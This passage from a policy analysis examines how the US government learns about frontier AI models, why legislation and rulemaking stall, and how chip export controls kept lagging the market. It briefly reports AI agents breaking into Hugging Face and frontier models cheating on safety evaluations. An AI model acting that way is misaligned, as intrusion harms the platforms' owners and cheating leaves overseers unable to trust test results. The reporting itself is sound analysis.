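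Two other congressional bodies do part of this work now. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, formed a science and technology team in 2019 that writes technology assessments and short primers. GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records but no general right to a private company's, so it could audit how CAISI spends its budget but could not demand to see an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings on bills and executive orders. It has no laboratory for testing models and cannot compel a company to talk.

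Members of Congress have been fairly frank about how little they knew about AI. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in a speech that lawmakers were in many ways starting from scratch, and that even experts were unsure which questions to ask. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, told The New York Times that year that he had to explain to colleagues that evil robots were not the main danger. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a university machine learning program in his seventies.

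Those remarks are three years old, and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act suggests that at least some members now know the subject well. But News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the midterm elections, a weak one on electricity costs. This is poor evidence of ignorance, because lawmakers who understand a technology can still disagree about what to do.

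### Four ways to find out

Officials learn the most through **voluntary access**, as long as the company cooperates. Under the center's agreements with developers, officials can get unreleased models and versions without the usual filters. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that testing under three of the agreements would take place in classified settings. But the company decides when to hand a model over. Under EO 14409, the government would have access for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. A developer may have used the model internally for much longer.

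**Subpoenas** let officials compel companies to disclose information instead of relying on them to volunteer it. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

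Internal documents and testimony can show what executives knew and when, which model tests cannot. But they mostly concern past events, and the FTC must generally keep what it collects confidential, so neither the public nor CAISI's testers can count on seeing it. The FTC can also order companies to file reports even when it suspects no violation. In January 2024 it ordered reports from five companies involved in partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and its staff published a report a year later.

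The president has a quicker way to compel disclosure. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness, allows surveys of companies. They propose asking frontier developers every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally. Biden's 2023 order used the same act to require test results. So the government now relies on voluntary disclosure partly by choice.

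**Whistleblowers** can tell officials things that nobody thought to ask about. But ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. An employee may also know only some of the facts or misjudge them, and an agency with few technical staff will struggle to tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

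**The government can run its own tests** without anyone's permission once a model's weights are public. The center downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers and dated its report July 8, 22 days after the model's release, which was fast for a small office. It found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help build an attack in the ten more realistic tasks.

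Designing new tests takes longer. Scale AI announced a partnership with the center in February 2025, and their first joint test, DualChem, appeared 20 months later. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale isn't neutral, since it sells training data to developers, and one of them, Meta, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. In July 2026, NIST announced a broader platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Models may also cheat, even on new questions. The center's British counterpart, UK AISI, reported the same month that it had found cheating in its own evaluations of frontier models.

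### When officials did know

Officials do not always learn late. They were well informed about GLM-5.2 because anyone could download it, and about some closed models and discoveries when the developer wanted them to be.

The government knew about Mythos well before Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw it and Fable. Eight weeks earlier, on April 17, 2026, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that the chief of staff was about to discuss the model with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Failure to notice the model therefore doesn't explain how the government handled the episode.

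Officials can learn late even in fields where the government has expertise, such as cryptography. The NSA employs a great many mathematicians to make and break codes, yet in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to pause this research and to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

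The NSA may already have known about some of these weaknesses and would have been unlikely to disclose them. Officials heard about the companies' work before the public did, and early enough to try to shape it, because the companies chose to tell them. The FTC's investigation could have made both companies more reluctant to confide in any part of the government, particularly because the FTC's chairman sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, but they evidently still shared these findings.

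Early notice to one agency is also only a start, because everyone who has to fix the problem needs to know something about it. NIST, which writes the federal encryption standards, would have to replace any that proved weak, and banks and software companies would then have to change their systems. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, the government has limited time to pass on what the companies told it.

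## Why does the law change slowly even when officials know?

On September 16, 2026, ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to hold urgent votes on AI legislation. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the members called such incidents warning shots. They wrote that House committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office.

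Officials can know about a problem and still not make a rule, because some lack the votes or the legal power and others have the power but don't want a rule. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills reach the floor, had said the day before that AI companies could police themselves. Better tests would have moved those bills only if they had changed Johnson's mind.

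### The long route through Congress

A bill normally needs a committee's approval and then a majority in each chamber. Senate rules let opponents block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. A bill that has not passed when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it in December.

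The committee stage is especially difficult for AI bills because so many committees have a claim to the subject. In September, three bipartisan proposals each relied on a different department. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte wanted to make Commerce responsible for safety. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models and were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a mandatory "kill switch" in powerful models and new authority for Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Different committees oversee these departments, and their chairs seldom give up jurisdiction willingly. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on another bill, and Roll Call judged that none had a critical mass of support.

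Members also disagree within each party. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected Obernolte and Trahan's draft of the Great American AI Act the same day they released it in June. Republican Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill instead, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer tried to get around the committee problem by asking every committee to contribute. In June he promised "exceedingly ambitious" legislation (Jalonick, 2023, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*). He also warned that AI would have "evolved into something new" by the time Congress acted (6abc, *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space*). In July he predicted a package within months (Bloomberg Government, *AI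 Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*). The effort produced a list of priorities in 2024 but no general AI law.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the delay on Schumer's decision to do much of the work in private. Secrecy may have reduced public support for the effort, but it can't be the main cause of the delay, since bills that later went through ordinary committees also stalled.

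Congress can pass laws quickly when its leaders and the president agree. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, became law in May 2025, about four months after its sponsors reintroduced it. The president's wife had campaigned for it. Bills on frontier models go through the same procedures, so procedure alone doesn't explain why they move more slowly. The many stages mostly hold up bills that someone powerful wants to stop. Trump has called the danger from AI a "hoax" and opposes new restrictions on American AI companies.

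### How an agency makes a rule

An agency can write a binding rule without a new statute, but only if an existing one gives it the power. If the Commerce Department decided it had the authority to require testing of every frontier model before release, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would normally require it to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, respond to the important ones and then publish a final rule with its reasons.

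A White House office reviews significant rules twice, before the proposal and before the final version, and can take 90 days each time. Agencies usually allow about 60 days for comments on such rules. A major rule then waits another 60 days to give Congress time to reject it. These periods alone total 300 days if both reviews take the full 90 days. If the middle trend in METR's data holds, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow nearly fivefold in that time.

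Drafting the rule and answering comments take longer still. The Government Accountability Office examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The two-year rulemaking assumed earlier would therefore be fairly quick. An order Trump signed in January 2025 makes new rules harder to issue by requiring agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose one.

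Some of this time is useful, especially when an agency knows little about the industry it regulates. If a proposed rule confuses a model with the product built around it, companies and outside researchers can point out the mistake before the rule takes effect.

Congress can also exempt an agency from notice and comment, as the export control statute does for BIS. This helps explain why Commerce could act so quickly against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Other agencies can skip comment if they show "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly.

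### What the courts will let an agency do

Companies can challenge a finished rule in court, and several doctrines now favor them.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims authority over a matter of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Broad wording in an old statute is not enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine and held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act to push the country's electricity generation away from coal. A federal license for every frontier model would very probably count as a major question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favors requiring government approval for dangerous models, but concludes that agencies would need a new statute to require it and that, even with one, rulemaking may be too slow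 for AI.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also affects smaller questions. For 40 years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* ended that practice. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may find the agency's expertise persuasive.

If Congress regulated "frontier developers" without defining the term, Commerce might apply the law to companies that only fine-tune someone else's model. Before 2024, a court would have upheld that reading if it was reasonable. Now the court must think it is the best reading, and the question may stay open through years of appeals. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent from the 2024 decision that made this change listed the rules for AI development among the matters that judges would now settle instead of agencies.

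There is a good argument for the ruling. Under *Chevron*, each new administration could reinterpret the same words, and companies had to adjust every time. A fixed meaning might suit the AI industry, which saw federal policy reverse in a day in January 2025. Congress can still let an agency define a term or update a threshold, but it must do so expressly. Members then have to agree on how much discretion to give the agency, a dispute that vague wording used to help them postpone.

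The First Amendment could limit even a clear statute. In the 1990s, the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get an arms-export license before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge held that software was speech and that the license was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. An appeals panel agreed about source code in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding precedent.

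Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect a licensing system for releases to survive a constitutional challenge if companies get adequate procedural safeguards. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The NSA reportedly only asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and an order would have invited a challenge on these grounds. No court has settled whether publishing weights is speech, so Mark and Scher's optimism about licensing may be premature. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models.

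### What a president can do alone

A president can issue an executive order quickly, but the order can't create a new crime or give CAISI the authority to make a company hand over a model. The next president can cancel it just as quickly, and Trump did this with Biden's AI order. A company that expects a cancellation has little reason to rebuild its safety procedures around the order.

Speed of signing is also different from speed of effect. Trump's order of December 11, 2025, which aimed to displace state AI laws, consisted mostly of instructions to begin something else. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, list them:

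- The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and was to withhold some money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The FTC was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
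- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill, which would leave alone state laws on child safety and states' own use of AI, among other subjects.

A judge must agree for the lawsuits to succeed, and the agencies can act only with authority from older statutes. Klapper and colleagues also expected both Republican- and Democratic-leaning states to argue that the order violated the constitutional division of power between the federal government and the states. The order immediately put pressure on state legislators, but it repealed no laws.

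### One national rule or many state ones

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the order could not do, and its members have been fighting over preemption since 2025. That July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

The June 2026 draft was narrower. For three years, it would freeze state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office acknowledged in a document that the freeze would displace California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarking. The office described frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. The bill itself did not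 distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Lawyers would often dispute the line between development and use. For example, a state that forbids chatbots to encourage suicide is regulating a product's behavior, but the developer may have to retrain the model to comply. The developer could then argue in court that the state was regulating development.

Supporters of a single national rule point out that developers sell the same model in every state. Training a separate version of Heron for California would be very expensive, so California's legislators may in effect write the rule for Texans, who never voted for them. Conflicting state rules would also multiply audit costs, which favor incumbents. Ripon Advance reported that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards to avoid such conflicts. Federal officials can also test models using classified information that states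 don't have.

Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not, as California did by requiring safety incidents to be reported. Brad Carson, head of the AI safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor under state legislation into a ceiling. If the federal rule fit the industry poorly, states could not fix the problem for three years. METR's middle trend implies roughly 330-fold growth in task length over that time. Such figures deserve heavy discounting, but three years is still a long time to rely on one rule.

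The case for state experiments is stronger for AI products than for model training. If Colorado regulates AI in hiring and Utah doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to job applicants. If California regulates how developers train frontier models, the developers will probably comply everywhere, leaving no unaffected state for comparison. That favors a national rule for development, provided it has some substance. Freezing state laws while imposing only weak federal duties would leave people with less protection than they have now.

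Proposals from November 2026 would instead keep stronger state laws in force and make federal law a minimum, like the federal minimum wage. Companies would get a common baseline but not the uniformity that makes federal duties attractive to them. Uniformity is the main thing that supporters of new duties can offer Republicans such as Scalise, who backs preemption. But the AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Carson's group all opposed the June draft because of preemption. A bill on testing and incident reports can therefore fail over preemption even when most members accept those requirements.

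### How much of the delay does industry money explain?

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, argues that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. He wrote that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it" (quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

The AI industry has a financial stake in regulation and spends money on politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favors light national regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Technology shares fell sharply after the November 2026 elections, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, according to Claims Journal's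 *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story.

But the companies don't all want the same thing. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Advocacy groups spend money too, and Carson's ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Large companies were already asking for regulation in 2023. Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them before. Such pleas are weak evidence of what companies will accept, because an executive can support regulation in general and still oppose every specific bill.

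The moratorium lost 99 to 1 even though large technology companies had lobbied for it, which is the best evidence that money doesn't decide everything. Donations are also hard to interpret, because companies give to candidates who already agree with them. A legislator who takes industry money and then votes against a bill might have voted the same way without the money. Many Republicans oppose regulation because they fear losing to China, and would probably oppose it without donations.

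Lobbying is more likely to matter in less visible decisions, such as a committee's choice not to schedule a bill. A bill must pass every stage to become law, so an industry that prefers the status quo needs to block it only once. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but public opinion has little effect if no bill comes to a vote.

### Congress after the November elections

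Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will take over the committees and their subpoena power on January 3, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

Trahan plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability when AI systems cause harm. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the Washington senator released a framework in October that includes a federal testing role. Cantwell has opposed preemption if the federal standard is too weak, so a compromise is at least possible.

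Getting enough votes is still difficult. In a letter published on November 19, Senator Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Even then, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. Overriding a veto would take 11, plus many more Republicans in the House.

Supporters might attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress must pass each year, such as the defense authorization bill. In early December, members were trying to do this with stricter chip export controls and were still seeking Trump's approval (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026). Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expected, and that a crisis could build enough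 support to overcome the president's opposition.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the bills. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI, a special panel outside the permanent committees, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Senator Gallego's office published a letter requesting a similar panel to study subjects from national security to elections and energy. Hickenlooper also suggested one to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the new majority.

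Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers because AI touches the work of every permanent committee in the Senate. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that he complained the Senate "moves like a glacier". Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been preparing an agenda with incoming committee chairs for months and would be ready in January. A tracker cited by Giella counted 16 senators for Schumer and six for Van Hollen in late November, with most of the rest undecided or silent.

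A dedicated committee could hire and keep specialists, and one set of hearings could replace several overlapping ones. Whether it would speed up legislation depends on whether it can send bills directly to the floor, which would remove a bottleneck. If it only studies the subject and "complements" other committees, as Hickenlooper put it, every bill still has to pass through the committees that delay it today.

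Senator Elissa Slotkin's model for an AI committee is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 and which could send bills to both chambers. It built up real expertise, but critics came to see it as a promoter of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A single AI committee would carry the same risk, because lobbyists could concentrate on its members. It also wouldn't reduce how many Republican votes Democrats need to end debate or override Trump's veto.

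## Why have chip export controls kept chasing the market?

Chip export controls avoid most of the delays that hold up other AI rules. Congress gave BIS its authority in 2018, the bureau can skip notice and comment, and members of both parties want to keep advanced chips out of China. The controls are also more technically detailed than any other federal rule on AI. Yet BIS has revised them repeatedly since October 2022, often because companies had found a lawful way around the previous version.

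### A line just below one chip

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip's value depends on how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a threshold for each. Exporters needed a license to send a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

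The processing score is simple to work out:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying that rate by the number of bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, could do 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had evidently set its threshold just below the A100.

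But a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions. In November 2022, about a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which was essentially an A100 with its chip-to-chip data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It slowed the newer H100 in much the same way and sold it as the H800. Slower links make large training runs less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. BIS had overestimated how much slower links would hinder training.

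BIS redrew the line in October 2023, eleven months after Nvidia announced the A800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped communication speed altogether. It kept the processing score, renamed "total processing performance", and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip now fell into the top band if it scored 4,800, or if it scored 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, gives the limits of a second band for weaker chips:

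- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a score of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The density threshold was meant to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Suppose a manufacturer divided an H100 into eight equal chips. Each would have a performance score of 1,979 but would still need a license because its density would remain 19.4. With ten chips, each would score 1,583 and not need a license, but the customer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

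The table applies both rules to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Score | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No license | License |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.4 | License | License |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.4 | No license | License |
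| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No license | No license |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 1.3% below the new limit of 2,400. Its memory was faster than the H100's, and neither rule measured memory speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits how quickly it can work. Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of this writing, because the model makes many attempts at each task.

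BIS designed the 2023 thresholds around training, and they suited the industry of that year fairly well. The rule fell behind the market when developers began to get more of their gains from post-training and from extra computing power during use, for which the H20 was better suited.

A limit can still work even if Nvidia designs a chip just under it. The H20 had 15% of the H100's processing power, so a company that wanted to train a large model would much rather have had H100s.

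### Quotas for the world, then sales to China

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to get ahead of the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended chip licensing to the whole world. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

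The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners faced few limits, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely barred from buying the chips. Most of the rest got national quotas, normally 790 million points of processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Supporters wanted the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. Nvidia and several governments objected that quotas would drive customers in friendly countries to Chinese suppliers.

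The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though people often describe the 2025 announcement as a repeal. The rescission also removed the control on model weights, five months after Commerce had applied export law to Anthropic's models.

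In the meantime, companies could not be sure which older requirements still applied. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how the retreat from the Diffusion Rule made this requirement unclear. BIS took more than a year to confirm, on May 31, 2026, that the requirement remained in force, although it only had to explain its own rules and did not need to learn anything about the industry.

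Policy on direct sales to China changed even more often. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20. In July it promised to grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to do so in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which matches the H100's processing score and has faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule finally included memory speed, but it allowed more sales. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. For instance, a company may not export more than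 half as much processing power as it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

China can therefore buy, with a license, a better chip than the one BIS set out to withhold in 2022. The administration has a reasonable argument for raising the threshold, because a fixed one becomes stricter as chips improve. The 2022 limit of 4,800 was 30% of the H100's score but is only 13% of the score of the B200, from Nvidia's next generation. The H200's score is 44% of the B200's, so selling it still keeps China behind. Supporters also say that sales keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software and take customers from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Chinese regulators may have agreed, since they discouraged companies from buying H20s in 2025.

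This argument is weak because a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The 50% cap limits quantity, but half of American shipments is a generous allowance for a country whose AI industry the controls are supposed to hold back.

### Renting the chips that China could not buy

Heron's developer rented its chips, and a Chinese developer can do the same. A data center company in Malaysia might lawfully buy Nvidia chips, and a customer in Beijing might train a model on them over the internet without the chips ever entering China. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not in itself an export.

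Officials noticed this gap early. In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked for comments on cloud services because it was concerned that China could use them to undermine the controls. The table shows the number of days from each step until the eventual rule took effect.

| Date | Step | Days to rule |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Financial Times reports that Chinese companies are renting restricted chips | about 1,350 |
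| October 25, 2023 | BIS publishes its concern about cloud services | 1,121 |
| September 9, 2024 | House passes the Remote Access Security Act, which lapses in the Senate | 801 |
| January 12, 2026 | House passes a new version | 311 |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS rule on remote access takes effect | 0 |

So BIS took just over three years to act on a gap that it had already identified in print. The House voted 369–22 for the second bill, which would have extended export law to remote access, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by Introl, a data center services company.

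Lack of legal power probably doesn't explain the delay. The November rule regulates shipments of chips instead of the rental of computing power. A company needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS already had power over chip shipments, so it could probably have written a similar rule in 2024.

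The timing had more to do with a scandal. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. In November 2026, the press reported on a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

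*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the affair. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule would help the department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

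Morrison Foerster notes that "significant" means more than 12 million points of processing performance in total. That is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. Frontier training runs use far more, but a customer renting 758 H100s for about five months could do as much computing as DeepSeek needed to train V3. DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing score as H100s.

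The rule adds up the computing power of data centers that share work over a network, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a training run among several sites. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected data centers and use it to answer customers' questions, which does not require the chips to work together. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer that hides its Chinese parent company may avoid the rule. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

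The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt. All five countries were in the quota group under the Diffusion Rule. If the Trump administration had enforced the Diffusion Rule, limits on large shipments to them would have applied 553 days earlier. The quotas may have been too broad, but they correctly included countries where buyers might pass chips on.

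### Smuggling

Other chips enter China illegally. A buyer in a third country might order servers, promise to use them there and then ship them to China. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

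Outside researchers disagreed even then. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody tracks chips after the first sale. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

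Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). That is partly fair. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which may resell them through distributors, so it does not always deal with the final user. But Nvidia designs the chips and could help trace them. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location.

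At the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries and remote access together (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), but they need different remedies. A location check would expose a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, but not a Chinese customer renting a chip in Singapore, because that chip is where its owner said it would be. To find that customer, officials need to know who is using the chip.

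Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk. Jensen Huang maintained that the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

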